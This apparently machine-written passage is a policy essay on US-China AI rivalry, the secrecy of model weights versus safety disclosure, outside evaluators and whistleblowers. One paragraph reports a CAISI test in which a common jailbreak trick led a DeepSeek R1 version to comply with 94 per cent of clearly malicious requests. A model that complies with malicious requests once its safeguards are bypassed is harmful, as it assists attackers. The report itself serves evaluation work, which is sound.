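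The rivalry comes from more than rhetoric, though. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a jury has convicted a Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. More careful language would not have prevented either the goal or the theft, but it might help American officials admit that they are ahead and therefore have some time.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

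The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made openness a separate subject of dispute. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, blamed the calls to protect closed models on fear of competitors.

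That suspicion is reasonable, since companies that sell closed models would gain from restrictions on open ones. Anthropic, one of those companies, stresses the danger of publishing a model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons. The danger is real whatever Anthropic's motives are. But open weights also let customers run a model without depending on its developer and outsiders test it without asking permission. CAISI and AISI could examine Kimi K3 in a way that few people can examine an American model.

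A company can guard its weights closely and still tell the public about its models' dangers. American companies usually keep their weights secret but publish long reports on what their models can do. Anthropic notes that many of China's 13 top developers published their weights, but only three had published any results of safety tests as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which testers used a common trick to get around models' safeguards. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

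A company might use security as an excuse to disclose less. Toner told the Senate that concern for intellectual property must not become a reason to withhold information about risks. The danger is greatest with models that companies use internally, because outsiders can learn about them only from the companies.

A sensible rule is to keep secret what would help a thief build or run a model, and to share what other people need in order to protect themselves:

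| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Only the systems that run the model |
| Unpublished training methods | The researchers who use them, and evaluators if a safety claim depends on them |
| Flaws that nobody has fixed yet | The people who can fix them, then everyone |
| Dangerous abilities of unreleased models | Evaluators and the government at once, the public in outline |
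| Results of safety tests, and accidents | The public, without instructions for causing harm |
| Thefts and break-ins | The government at once, the public when this no longer helps the intruder |

Some information belongs in more than one row. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both safer and much better products, so a company that published such a method for safety's sake would also help its competitors build better products. Even a general description of a model's abilities can help competitors by showing that an approach works, as OpenAI's first reasoning models did.

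Oversight also brings more people into contact with secrets. Amodei's outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, so they would be just as attractive to a foreign spy. A company could vet them as strictly as its own staff and have them work on its premises. They need to study how a model behaves and how the company trains it, but they seldom need a copy of the weights.

Employees are another important source of information. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes would be an effective way to check many kinds of promise. Tight security could make whistleblowing harder, because a company that inspects its researchers' posts and keeps teams from knowing about each other's work can more easily hide a safety problem. Before demanding such measures, a government would need to give employees a protected way to report dangers to someone cleared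 to hear about them. It would also have to be more open, because the public can't judge whether tests of AI models are any good when the testing framework is secret, like the one Washington completed in August 2026.

### A bigger lead is a bigger threat

The case that security calms the competition is strongest when the lead is long. If a country slowed its research by a quarter for two years while its rival kept up its pace, it would lose six months of its lead. That would erase a six-month lead but leave a year of an 18-month one. Better security would also have to save more of the lead than it used up, as in the break-even example, or it would give the country no extra room to slow down.

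But a longer American lead gives China more to fear, and one long enough to make American companies feel safe could make China desperate. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Chinese leaders might decide they had to negotiate, as Anthropic hopes when it says talks with China will go best while America is far ahead. Or they might decide to sabotage American projects before it was too late.

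Chinese leaders would have less reason to panic if they could see the United States using its lead to work on safety. They now have little evidence of this. American companies still release better models every few months, the president says the winner takes everything, and nobody has offered China a way to check what happens inside the companies. An outside evaluator could tell Congress that Anthropic had slowed down, but Chinese leaders would not put much trust in an American evaluator.

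In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the agreement. They can use it to warn each other about accidents, but not to prove that a company has stopped a training run. That would require inspectors or the kind of hardware that Scher and Thiergart describe. A government that starts building SL5 data centres now could include that hardware from the beginning, which would probably be easier than adding it once the sites are secured.
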